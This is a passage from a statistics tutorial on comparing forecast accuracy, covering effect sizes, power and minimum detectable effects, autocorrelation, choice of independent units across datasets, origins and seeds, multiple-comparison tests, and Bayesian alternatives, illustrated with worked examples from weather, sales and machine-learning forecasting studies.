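A larger effect can have a larger p-value than a smaller one. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (Siegert, 2026) compared weather models run in their usual 32-bit arithmetic and in two 16-bit formats, using the same 52 starting dates. In Pangu-Weather's ten-day temperature forecasts, one 16-bit format raised the average error by 0.2% and the other lowered it by 0.6%. Only the 0.2% change was significant, because it varied much less from date to date.

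### Effects in the forecast's own units

The mean error and the mean loss differential are the simplest effect sizes. The twelve errors have a mean of 5 units of sales. For the comparison with the forecast that was always 5 units higher, the mean differential under squared loss is 25, but few readers can interpret squared units. It is clearer to report that the root mean squared error falls from 7.36 to 5.40, or the mean absolute error from 6.5 to 4.7.

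A relative measure helps readers who do not know the scale of the series. The skill score of forecast 2 against forecast 1 is

skill = 1 − (average loss of forecast 2)/(average loss of forecast 1).

The skill score is 0 when the two forecasts are equally accurate, 1 when forecast 2 is perfect, and negative when forecast 2 is worse. For the higher forecast, the score is 1 − 29.17/54.17 = 0.46 under squared loss, 0.27 with root mean squared errors and 0.28 with absolute errors. A report has to name the loss because the same comparison can be described as "46% better" or "27% better".

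Joy, Kabir and Niger (2025), in *Attention-Enhanced LSTM Modeling for Improved Temperature and Rainfall Forecasting in Bangladesh*, compared a neural network with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. On 220 test months of rainfall, the network's mean squared error was 1,284 mm², against 2,721 mm² for XGBoost. The network's error was 53% lower by this measure, 31% lower by root mean squared error and 21% lower by mean absolute error. The paper also describes XGBoost's squared error as 53% higher than the network's, but it is 112% higher, because that percentage is relative to the network's smaller error.

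A skill score should divide one forecast's average error by the other's, because averaging the monthly error ratios can give the opposite answer. In the twelve-error record, the higher forecast's mean absolute error is 28% lower than the original forecast's, but the monthly ratios average 1.28, which would make the higher forecast look 28% worse. This is mostly due to the eighth month, when the original forecast missed by only 1 and the higher one by 6, a ratio of 6.

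Even a ratio of averages is unstable when the reference forecast is almost perfect. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) uses scaled errors, which divide a forecast's errors by those of a naive method. One of its 47 electricity series, a nearly constant record of Danish hydroelectric output, raised the group's average score for two neural models to about a million. The ranking of the models was the same with and without that series. Ranks limit the effect of such outliers, but they would also hide a forecast whose errors really were a million times larger.

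Weather forecasters have a more intuitive unit, the forecast range gained or lost. Errors grow with the horizon, so a change in error can be converted into how many hours earlier or later a forecast reaches the same error. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, equates a 1% change in error with about one hour. The more accurate of Siegert's two 16-bit formats changed the average error by at most 1.4% and shortened the forecast range by no more than two hours, even ten days ahead. A shop could similarly report that a new method forecasts three months ahead as accurately as the old one forecast two months ahead.

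### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the effect size that corresponds to the signed-rank test. The analyst averages every pair of errors, including each error paired with itself, and takes the median of these averages. Twelve errors give 78 averages. The middle two here are 5 and 5.5, so the estimate is 5.25 units.

The same averages give a confidence interval. With twelve errors, the signed-rank test rejects at the 5% level when the smaller rank sum is 13 or less, so the interval runs from the 14th smallest average (1.5) to the 14th largest (9). It assumes independent errors, so it is too narrow for this record.

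Unusual errors have little influence on the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. The very large order in the earlier example raises the mean from 5 to 9 but the estimate only to 5.75. This is an advantage if the order was a recording mistake and a disadvantage if the shop had to pay for it. In the earlier example with monthly savings of 1 to 11 and then a loss of 66, the mean is zero but the estimate is 5.5 in favour of forecast 2. The estimate measures the centre of a symmetric distribution, and those differentials are far from symmetric.

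### Wins, ranks and standardized means

The win rate is the share of dates on which forecast 2 has the smaller loss. For forecast errors, the equivalent is the share that are positive, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. The measure is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of each win and is imprecise in a short record. Even if the errors are independent, the exact 95% interval around 75% runs from 43% to 95%.

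The rank-biserial correlation includes some information about size. It is the difference between the two rank sums as a share of their total:

r = (W⁺ − W⁻)/(n(n+1)/2).

For the twelve errors, r = (69 − 9)/78 = 0.77. The value of r ranges from −1, when every difference is negative, to 1, when every difference is positive. The sign is useful because some software reports only the smaller rank sum, which does not show which forecast is better. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) uses the sign to show which of two language models scored higher.

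Another effect size for the signed-rank test is also written r. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), a study of software for clinicians, computes it by dividing the test's standardized score by √n. For the twelve errors, this gives 2.35/√12 = 0.68 instead of 0.77. With twelve errors, this r cannot exceed 0.88, its value when all twelve are positive. Because both measures are written r, an analyst who reports r has to state the formula.

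The standardized mean divides the mean by the standard deviation of the differences, here 5/5.64 = 0.89. In small samples this ratio is too large on average, because samples that happen to have a small standard deviation raise it more than samples with a large one lower it. Larry Hedges's correction multiplies it by approximately

1 − 3/(4(n − 1) − 1),

which is 0.93 for twelve errors and brings the estimate down to 0.82.

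The standardized mean has no units, so readers can compare it across series but cannot tell from it whether the bias is 5 units or 5,000. Without the correction, it equals the ordinary t-statistic divided by √n. The table gives each measure for the bias of the original forecast and for the comparison of that forecast with the higher one under squared loss.

| Measure | Bias of the original forecast | Higher forecast against the original |
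|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 units | 25 squared units |
| Skill score | does not apply | 0.46 |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimate | 5.25 units | 27.5 squared units |
| Share positive, or win rate | 75% | 67% |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Standardized mean, corrected | 0.82 | 0.41 |

### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Researchers often attach verbal labels to unitless effect sizes, but the two sets of labels described here do not suit forecasts. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling standardized differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, as rough guides for behavioural research. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026), a study of methods for locating software bugs, uses cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 from earlier literature for the rank-biserial correlation.

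One reason is that the standard deviation in the denominator measures different things. In a psychology experiment that compares two groups, it usually measures how much people differ, whereas in a forecast comparison it measures how much the gap in accuracy varies from date to date. That variation depends on how similar the two forecasts are. The earlier rival that was exactly 1 unit closer every month has differentials with a standard deviation of zero, so its standardized effect is infinite, but its mean absolute error is only 15% lower.

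A "small" effect may matter in practice. Geer removed one of seven satellite instruments of the same type from the forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and compared 1,885 pairs of forecasts. The average error in five-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface rose by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.76 metres, so the standardized effect was 0.10, half of Cohen's threshold for "small". The centre's forecasts improve by about 2% a year, so the increase in error from removing this one instrument equals about three months of improvement.

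In short records, chance alone can also produce a "large" effect. With twelve independent, unbiased errors, the rank-biserial correlation has a standard deviation of 0.33 and reaches 0.5 in absolute value, the threshold for "large", in 13% of records. If the errors have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, that share rises to about a third. The standardized mean of 0.89 is also uncertain, with a rough 95% interval, assuming independence, from 0.2 ("small") to 1.6 (twice the threshold for "large").

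### Autocorrelation inflates standardized effects

Positive autocorrelation widens the uncertainty around every measure above. It also biases the standardized mean away from zero. Deviations from the record's own mean make runs look smaller than they are, as they also do in estimates of autocorrelation, so the sample standard deviation is too small.

The size of this bias follows from the variance of the mean. The squared deviations from the sample mean add up to the squared deviations from the true mean, minus n times the squared error of the sample mean. The first sum averages nσ². The sample mean has variance Vσ²/n, where V is the variance inflation, so the part subtracted averages Vσ². Dividing by n − 1 gives the expected sample variance:

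E[s²] = σ²(n − V)/(n − 1).

Independent errors have V = 1, so the expected sample variance is σ². For twelve errors from a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.5, V is 2.67 (it approaches 3 as the record lengthens), and the expected sample variance is 0.85σ², or 15% too low. The standard deviation is about 8% too low, which makes the standardized mean about 9% too high. Hedges's correction assumes independent errors, so it does not remove this bias. Applying Hedges's correction and also correcting for autocorrelation would reduce the estimate for the twelve-error record from 0.89 to about 0.76, if ρ is 0.5.

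Long horizons make the problem worse. For two years of monthly naive forecasts of a random walk a year ahead, V is about 10. The sample variance is then 39% too low on average, and the standardized effect is about 28% too high. The mean error does not have this bias, which is a good reason to report effects in the units of the forecast.

### Resampling the errors

An analyst can also estimate a standardized effect by resampling. For their rainfall forecasts, Joy and colleagues computed Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of each model's errors. The network's advantage over XGBoost was −0.37, which they described as "small to medium", although the network had halved the squared error. They acknowledged that the method was exploratory and that d is poorly suited to aggregated scores.

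An effect size depends on which standard deviation is in the denominator. The standard deviation of the individual errors measures how much they vary from month to month. The standard deviation of the 1,000 resampled averages is a standard error, which shrinks as the record grows, so dividing by it gives something close to a t-statistic. For the twelve errors, dividing by the standard error would change the standardized mean from 0.89 to about 3.2. The confidence intervals that Joy and colleagues published for squared error imply that dividing by the standard error would have given about 3, so their reported −0.37 probably comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the individual errors.

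Resampling the two models' errors separately also discards the pairing, so d measures the network's advantage relative to rainfall variation that affects both models. A better procedure resamples blocks of months, as Coroneo and Iacone do, to preserve runs in the errors, and keeps both models' errors for each month together. Each resample gives a new mean differential or skill score, and the spread of these values gives a confidence interval for the effect. Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the interval more stable but adds no information about the forecasts.

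### What a short record can detect

Before running a test, an analyst can calculate the smallest effect it is likely to find. The minimum detectable effect is the true difference that a test would find significant in 80% of records. Siegert gives the formula for a paired t-test at the 5% level:

δ = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈) × s/√n,

where t₀.₉₇₅ and t₀.₈ are percentiles of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The first term gives the threshold for significance. A true effect exactly at the threshold would produce a significant result only about half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. The second term adds the margin that raises this to 80%.

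With twelve independent pairs, δ is (2.20 + 0.88)/√12 = 0.89 standard deviations. The table gives δ for other record lengths and its equivalent in units of sales, based on the standard deviation of the twelve-error record.

| Independent forecasts | Minimum detectable effect, standard deviations | In units of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.43 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| 52 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
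| 120 | 0.26 | 1.5 |

The shop would need about 250 independent months, or 21 years, to detect a bias of 1 unit. Autocorrelation raises all these figures. With an effective sample size of 4, the standard error of the mean for the twelve errors is 2.82 instead of 1.63, and the minimum detectable bias rises from 5.0 to about 8.7 units. It rises further once the critical value allows for error in estimating the autocorrelation.

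The bias observed in the twelve-error record happens to equal the minimum detectable effect of 5.0, but this does not mean the test had 80% power. Calculating power by taking the observed effect as the true one only restates the p-value. An observed effect exactly at the 5% significance threshold, for example, always gives a power of about 50%, whatever the true effect.

Geer's satellite experiment shows that a small improvement can take many forecasts to detect. With 60 forecasts, about a month of testing at two a day, a change in the five-day error has to exceed about 1% to be significant. Geer also found that when two copies of the system differ only in tiny numerical details, their errors can differ by 1% over 60 forecasts by chance. Removing the satellite instrument changed the error by half that much, and only five of the 31 separate blocks of 60 forecasts showed a significant change.

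Siegert's formula and Geer's figures imply that a test would need about 750 independent forecasts to detect the 0.5% change with 80% power. The paired differences had an autocorrelation of 0.15 at lag one and 0.07 at lag two, which raises the requirement to nearly 1,100, or eighteen months of forecasts. A test on the centre's usual 360 forecasts would miss the change at least half the time.

Climate scientists have fewer forecasts to work with. Siegert and colleagues simulated their 17-year comparisons, treating the observed correlations as the true ones, and found power below 80% in three of the four regions. Reaching 80% would take more than 40 years of forecasts in those three regions, but only ten in northeastern Brazil. This calculation is probably optimistic, because it relies on observed differences. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects European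 winters, they estimated that detecting a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 would take 120 winters.

Results for economic forecasts are similar. In a simulation by Shin and Schor, one forecaster averaged the last 25 values of a series and the other averaged the last 175. With critical values that kept the false rejection rate at exactly 5%, the original Diebold–Mariano test detected the difference between their one-step forecasts in 7% of records of 25 forecasts, 14% with 75, 22% with 175 and 89% with 1,000.

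The number of dates can also overstate the information in a record. For forecasts of extreme outcomes, such as the level that sales will exceed in one month out of twenty, *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) argues that the sample size is the number of times the outcome crosses that level. On average, that would be less than once in twelve months and twelve times in twenty years.

### Significant results from weak tests

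Low power also distorts the estimates that reach significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average magnitude of the significant estimates divided by that of the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. Estimates must then be much larger in magnitude than the true effect to reach significance, and a few of those that do have the wrong sign.

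"Beyond Power Calculations" (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) examines a study that found a 17-percentage-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Polls show that preferences move little during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin assumed a true difference of at most 2 points. With a true difference of 2 points and a standard error of 8.1 points, the test has a power of 6%. Significant results from such a study would overstate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

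To apply the same calculation to forecasts, suppose the true bias behind the twelve-error record were 2 units and the errors were independent. A t-test would find the bias significant 18% of the time, and only when the estimated bias was at least 3.6 units. The significant estimates would average 4.6 units, more than twice the true bias. Forecasters who corrected only the forecasts whose bias was significant would tend to overcorrect them. In Geer's case, 60 forecasts could show a significant loss from removing the instrument only if the estimated loss was at least 2.5 times the true loss.

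Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed true effect should come from outside the data, because an estimate from the same short record is likely to be exaggerated too. Forecasters may have better outside sources than psychologists do, such as the forecast bias in earlier years, on similar products or at shorter horizons. When these sources disagree, the analyst can repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

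Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use Type S and Type M error calculations himself, since he does not want to summarize results by significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, because the 2014 paper recommended the calculations both before and after data collection. Gelman's practice is compatible with that recommendation, because exaggeration arises when people select estimates by their significance, and an analyst who reports every estimate with its interval does not make that selection. Readers of published comparisons still have to allow for exaggeration, since authors and journals may have selected the significant ones.

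### Wording the result

Results that are not significant need the most careful wording. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 over 966 test days. The average of ten neural networks' forecasts had a root mean squared error of 53.90 index points, against 53.16 for the naive forecast. The mean loss differential was 79.5 squared points in favour of the naive forecast (Diebold–Mariano statistic 1.35, p = 0.178).

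They declined to conclude that the networks matched the naive forecast, and wrote that the test set "lacks the statistical power to demonstrate any meaningful difference". This is much better than claiming equality, but an interval is more informative. Dividing the mean differential of 79.5 by the test statistic of 1.35 gives a standard error of about 59, so the 95% interval for the differential runs from −36 to 195 squared points. The naive forecast's mean squared error was 2,826, so the networks' error was 2.8% higher, with an interval from 1.3% lower to 6.9% higher. These percentages treat the naive forecast's error as fixed and the daily differentials as uncorrelated.

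The interval changes the practical conclusion. The minimum detectable effect is about 165 squared points, or 5.8%, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. But an improvement of more than about 1.3% over the naive forecast lies outside the interval, and an investor hoping for a large gain from the networks has good reason to look elsewhere. A suitable report of the result would be:

Over 966 daily forecasts, the networks' mean squared error was 2.8% higher than the naive forecast's (95% interval: 1.3% lower to 6.9% higher; Diebold–Mariano test, p = 0.18). It is unclear from these data which is more accurate, but there is little evidence that the networks improve on the naive forecast by more than about 1%.

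To judge whether two forecasts are close enough to treat as equal, the analyst needs an equivalence test with a tolerance chosen beforehand.

For the twelve-error record, the report should use an interval that allows for autocorrelation, such as the fixed-smoothing one, and should state the horizon because it determines the overlap between errors. Rank-based measures can go in a table, but the main result belongs in units that the shop uses:

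> Over twelve monthly forecasts made two months ahead, sales averaged 5.0 units above the forecast (95% interval −2.5 to 12.5; Bartlett long-run variance, bandwidth 5, fixed-smoothing critical values).

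## Tests across many series, forecast origins and training runs

The S&P 500 comparison covers one index over one stretch of days. Machine learning researchers usually want to show that a new method forecasts better in general, so they score it and a rival on several datasets and run a paired test on the scores, often the signed-rank test. Each pair consists of the two methods' average errors on one dataset. The sample size is the number of independent units behind the scores, and many papers overstate it.

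### Seven datasets, 28 scores

Benchmarks for long-range forecasting typically score every method at four horizons, such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, so seven datasets give 28 pairs of scores. If the new method wins all 28, a two-sided signed-rank test gives a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹. If the analyst first averages the four horizons within each dataset, seven pairs remain and the p-value cannot fall below 0.016.

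The test on seven pairs is the sound one, because a method that suits a dataset tends to do well on it at every horizon, so the differences at those horizons are not independent. The scores also share outcomes, since a 192-step forecast includes the first 96 steps. Suppose the four differences from each dataset have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The variance of the overall mean is then 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 times what it would be if they were independent. With many datasets, a t-test at the 5% level that assumes independence would reject a true null 29% of the time.

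In *Sequence Complementor*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the signed-rank test to compare their neural network with a baseline "across different datasets". For squared error, they report a rank sum of 26 and a p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. Under the normal approximation, those figures imply about 39 pairs. The paper has squared-error scores for only nine datasets, and nine pairs could not give a p-value below about 0.004, so the test must have counted several scores from each dataset.

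Even the number of datasets can overstate the number of independent sources. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues added their component to another network, iTransformer, and the squared error fell in all 24 combinations of six datasets and four horizons. A signed-rank test would give p ≈ 10⁻⁷ on the 24 pairs and 0.031 on the six datasets. But two of the datasets, ETTh1 and ETTm1, are hourly and 15-minute readings from the same electricity transformer, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 are the same pair for another transformer. With only four separate sources, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. The component may well help, but four sources are too few for this test to show it.

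### What each unit can support

A forecasting experiment can be divided into units in at least six ways. The choice determines which claim the test supports.

| Unit | Having more of them supports a claim about | Why they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Later dates of the same series | Conditions persist and forecast periods overlap |
| Forecast origin | Later forecasts by the same method | Forecasts issued close together share outcomes and training data |
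| Horizon step | Other steps of the same forecasts | One shock after the origin affects many later steps |
| Series | Similar series over the same period | The same weather, holidays or market moves affect many series |
| Dataset | Other forecasting problems of the same kind | Collections reuse sources and favour certain fields |
| Random seed | Other training runs on the same data | Every run faces the same outcomes |

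A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights. Training runs with different seeds are independent, but they all share one test set. Running a thousand seeds would therefore show very precisely which method does better on the outcomes in that test set, but not which would do better on the next month's outcomes.

### Forecast origins

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lift Out, Kick In*, used the forecast origin as the unit of their test. Their model, Loki, estimates the effects of known events such as holidays separately from the rest of the series. On each of five datasets, they compared Loki with whichever of 18 rival models had the lowest error on that dataset. They averaged each model's absolute errors over the training seeds, then averaged the differences between the two models over everything forecast from the same origin.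 They ran a Diebold–Mariano test on these averages, one per origin, with a variance that allows for overlap between origins.

| Dataset | Test windows | Origins | Reduction in error | Origins won | p-value | Seeds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | 35,600 | 178 | 3.0% | 80% | 0.010 | 5 of 5 |
| TaxiBJ (Beijing traffic) | 20,480 | 20 | 5.3% | 80% | 0.20 | 4 of 5 |
| M5 (Walmart sales) | 70 | 1 | 6.0% | – | – | 5 of 5 |
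| Rossmann (store sales) | 151,470 | 162 | 11.7% | 98% | below 0.001 | 5 of 5 |
| Seoul bike rentals | 73 | 73 | 2.2% | 59% | 0.85 | 3 of 5 |

The TaxiBJ row shows how much the unit matters. The 20,480 test windows are 1,024 squares on a map of Beijing, each forecast from the same 20 origins. Each window holds 48 half-hours of two variables, which gives nearly two million errors, but they aren't independent, since a rainy day affects traffic across the whole city. With origins as the unit, the 5.3% gain has a p-value of 0.20, which implies a 95% interval from about 3% worse to 14% better. Loki had the lower error at 16 of the 20 origins, and a sign test on that count would give p = 0.012 if the origins were independent. The two tests probably disagree because a few origins have much larger differences than the rest, which affects the mean but not the count.

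On M5, all 70 test windows start from one origin, so Zhu and colleagues ran no statistical test. The 6.0% gain could be typical of the method or particular to the 28 days forecast. On Rossmann, 162 daily origins with a 28-day horizon cover about 189 days, or fewer than seven non-overlapping 28-day periods. A gain of 11.7% with wins at 98% of origins is still convincing.

Overlap is harder to dismiss when every origin points the same way. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, studied models built from decision trees, which cannot in practice predict a value far above the largest one in their training data. Trained on individual customers or products and then asked for the total, such a model forecasts far too low. A corrected version had the smaller error at all 12 origins on a company's sales, all 24 on Australian tourism and all 10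 on M5. The signed-rank test therefore gave its smallest possible one-sided p-values, 2⁻ⁿ for n origins:

- 0.0002 for 12 origins
- 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 24 origins
- 0.001 for 10 origins.

Islam and Mohammed acknowledge that the origins overlap and are not independent, and they treat the p-values as confirming a large effect, not as exact probabilities. They also offer the sign test, which needs independent origins too. If the ten M5 origins carried only as much information as two independent ones, the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 0.25.

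Their conclusion does not depend on these tests, because the correction cut the average percentage error from 98% to 9.5% on company sales, from 96% to 11% on tourism and from 99.8% to 12.6% on M5, and the cause of the failure is well understood. A 2% gain across ten overlapping origins would give the same signed-rank p-value if all ten differences had the same sign, but it would deserve much less confidence.

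### Training runs

An analyst who trains each model only once can rank the models wrongly. Islam and Mohammed trained corrected models with eight seeds each and forecast the same five months. LightGBM, a widely used tree library, had errors from 15.7% to 49.8%, with a mean of 31.9%. XGBoost, another tree library, had errors from 11.1% to 18.3%, with a mean of 13.9%. XGBoost was clearly more reliable, but a single run of each could have put LightGBM ahead if it had used LightGBM's best seed and XGBoost's worst.

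The remedy is to average over seeds before testing across dates or origins. Averaging the errors, as Zhu and colleagues did, estimates how accurate a typical single run is. Averaging the forecasts and then scoring them evaluates an ensemble, which is usually more accurate than its members. Counting how many seeds each model wins is less useful, because five wins out of five cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, and pairing runs by seed number is arbitrary when the models have different designs.

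Researchers also produce extra scores by retraining on different parts of one dataset. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts and hold out each in turn, and they often repeat the procedure ten times with new splits. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, give an example with two classifiers, programs that assign items to categories. The 100 differences in accuracy have a mean of −0.0194 and a standard deviation of 0.0158, so an ordinary t-test gives t = −12.3. But the training sets overlap heavily, and Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proved that no unbiased estimate of the resulting correlation exists. They proposed an approximation that replaces the 1/n in the variance of the mean with

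1/n + (size of test set)/(size of training set).

With ten folds, this is 1/100 + 1/9 = 0.121. The t-statistic shrinks to −3.52, and the 100 differences carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Forecasters who retrain at every origin on an expanding history also reuse most of their training data.

### Many series over the same few days

Many series may not amount to a large sample if they are all scored over the same short period. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset*, compared eight forecasting methods on 1,584 digital tokens traded on the Solana blockchain. Two of the methods, Chronos and TimeGPT, are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. The final scores all came from one three-day period, 14 to 16 March 2025.

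Chronos, after further training on the tokens, had a lower percentage error than a seasonal naive forecast on 683 of the 1,584 tokens. If the tokens were independent, a sign test would favour the naive forecast with p = 4 × 10⁻⁸. But token prices respond to the same market, and Xiao and colleagues themselves document peaks in trading across the whole dataset. If the results of any two tokens have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for N tokens is

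N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.05, the 1,584 tokens have an effective sample size of about 20, and the p-value rises to 0.54. Adding more tokens would barely increase the effective sample size, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ = 20.

Xiao and colleagues describe the Friedman test, pairwise signed-rank tests and a mixed-effects model, all with the token as the unit of analysis. The mixed-effects model treats each error as the sum of an overall mean, a method effect, a token effect and random noise. The token effect accounts for tokens that are hard for every method to forecast. However, the model assumes that the noise is independent across tokens, so it does not account for a market move that favours one method on most tokens at once.

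None of these tests uses resampling, and with one forecast period there would be little to resample. With many origins, an analyst could use a block bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive origins and keeps all the series together at each origin. The spread of the resampled averages would reflect the market-wide moves that tests across tokens leave out.

A significance test also assumes the scores are valid. In the same benchmark, the statistical model Prophet had a median percentage error of 0.4%, against 15% for the seasonal naive forecast and 14% for the best neural network. An error this small on such volatile tokens probably means there was a fault in the evaluation, such as test data reaching the model, and a p-value would only make the result look more convincing.

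### Comparing more than two methods

Most papers compare several methods at once. The usual procedure follows Janez Demšar's 2006 paper on comparing classifiers. It first tests whether all the methods perform equally, and compares pairs of methods only if that test rejects equal performance.

The opening test is the Friedman test. On each dataset the analyst ranks the methods from 1 for the lowest error to k for the highest, then averages each method's ranks over the N datasets. If the methods were equally good, the average ranks would all be close to (k + 1)/2. The statistic measures how far they spread:

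χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (sum of squared average ranks) − 3N(k + 1).

For a large collection, the Friedman statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis, where k is the number of methods compared. The mean absolute errors published by Zhu and colleagues give these ranks for Loki and three competing methods.

| Method | Ride-hailing | TaxiBJ | M5 | Rossmann | Seoul | Average rank |
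|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loki | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| TFT | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| PatchTST | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| DLinear | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |

The squared average ranks sum to 29.04, so χ² = 3 × 29.04 − 75 = 12.1 and p = 0.007. The Iman–Davenport version, which converts the statistic to an F-test for small collections, gives p = 0.0001. The two p-values differ this much because there are only five datasets, but both tests reject the hypothesis that the four methods perform equally.

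Next, the analyst runs a signed-rank test on each pair of methods. Four methods make six pairs, and running six tests at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false rejection. Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%, however the tests are related. The analyst compares the smallest of the m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, rejecting each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

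With five datasets, no signed-rank p-value can be below 0.0625, so none of the six pairs can be significant at the 0.05 level, even without Holm's correction. With the correction, the smallest p-value must be 0.0083 or less, which requires at least eight datasets. Comparing one new method with 18 rivals requires at least ten, and with exactly ten, the method must win on every dataset. The correction matters less for Zhu and colleagues' four tests across origins, where the p-values of 0.010 and below 0.001 both remain significant.

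The Nemenyi test, another follow-up to Friedman, compares average ranks directly. Two methods differ significantly at the 5% level if their average ranks are further apart than the critical distance,

CD = q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q depends on the number of methods and is 2.57 for four. With five datasets the distance is 2.1, so Loki differs significantly from DLinear but not from TFT or PatchTST. Papers often draw this result as a critical-difference diagram, a line of average ranks with bars joining the methods that the test cannot separate.

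Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the critical distance depends on the collection as well as on the methods. With very many series, it becomes so small that slight differences in rank are significant. For example, it is 0.26 for eight methods and 1,584 series. Adding poor methods increases it. If four more methods came last on all five datasets, the ranks of Loki and its three rivals would not change, but the critical distance would rise from 2.1 to 4.7 and Loki's lead over DLinear would no longer be significant. Pairwise signed-rank tests partly avoid this problem because each uses only the errors of the two methods compared, but extra methods still make Holm's correction stricter. For comparing a new method with several rivals, Hewamalage and colleagues repeat Demšar's advice to use procedures designed for a single control, such as Bonferroni–Dunn or Hochberg, which test fewer pairs.

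### Probabilities in place of p-values

Benavoli and colleagues, including Demšar, later argued that machine learning should abandon these tests. Two different methods almost never have exactly equal accuracy, so the null hypothesis is almost always false and enough data will reject it. In one of their comparisons, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the accuracy differences and 0.048 with all 100, although the two classifiers' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

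They propose a Bayesian analysis, which uses the data to update a prior distribution for the true difference to a posterior distribution. The analyst also defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as one percentage point of accuracy either way. The analysis gives three probabilities: that the first method is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent. Under a simple rule, the analyst accepts any of these conclusions whose probability exceeds 0.95. That threshold follows from treating a wrong decision as 20 times as bad as making none.

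In 540 comparisons between five classifiers on 54 datasets, the ordinary tests rejected equality 199 times. The Bayesian analysis found a practical difference in 142 of those cases, equivalence in 6, and too little evidence in 51. It also found equivalence in 74 of the 341 comparisons where the ordinary tests did not reject equality.

The region of practical equivalence plays the same role as the tolerance in an equivalence test, and on a single dataset the arithmetic is nearly identical. With the prior that Benavoli and colleagues use, the posterior is the t distribution used in the ordinary t-test. For the twelve-error record, treating the errors as independent, the probability that the bias lies within ±10 units is 0.995, and within ±6 it is 0.72. These are one minus the equivalence test's p-values of 0.005 and 0.28. The Bayesian analysis gives readers the kind of statement they already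 tend to take from a p-value, but the statement holds only if they accept a prior that favours no value of the bias.

For comparisons across datasets, their alternatives include a Bayesian signed-rank test. It repeatedly gives the datasets random weights that sum to one. For each set of weights, it calculates the probabilities that the average difference of two datasets, drawn at random using those weights, falls below, inside or above the region of practical equivalence. After thousands of sets, the analyst reports how often each of the three outcomes was the most probable. The prior is usually a small weight on a difference of zero. Without this weight, the average probability for each region equals the share of the pairwise averages used in the Hodges–Lehmann estimate that fall in that region.

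In the iTransformer experiment, the added component cut the squared error on the six datasets by 0.9%, 1.7%, 1.9%, 2.5%, 3.5% and 3.8%. These give 21 pairwise averages, counting each value paired with itself. If a change of less than 1% is too small to matter, 20 of the 21 averages are above the limit. If the limit is 2%, only 14 are. The ordinary signed-rank p-value is 0.031 in both cases because it does not depend on how large a gain must be to be useful.

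The Bayesian version still treats each dataset as an independent draw from the problems the analyst cares about. Entering all 24 scores would make it as overconfident as the ordinary test, and either method would count the two pairs of electricity datasets twice. Benchmark collections are also not random samples. Four of the eight main long-range datasets in Chen and colleagues' paper come from electricity transformers, so a high probability that a method is better would be little evidence of how well it forecasts retail sales.
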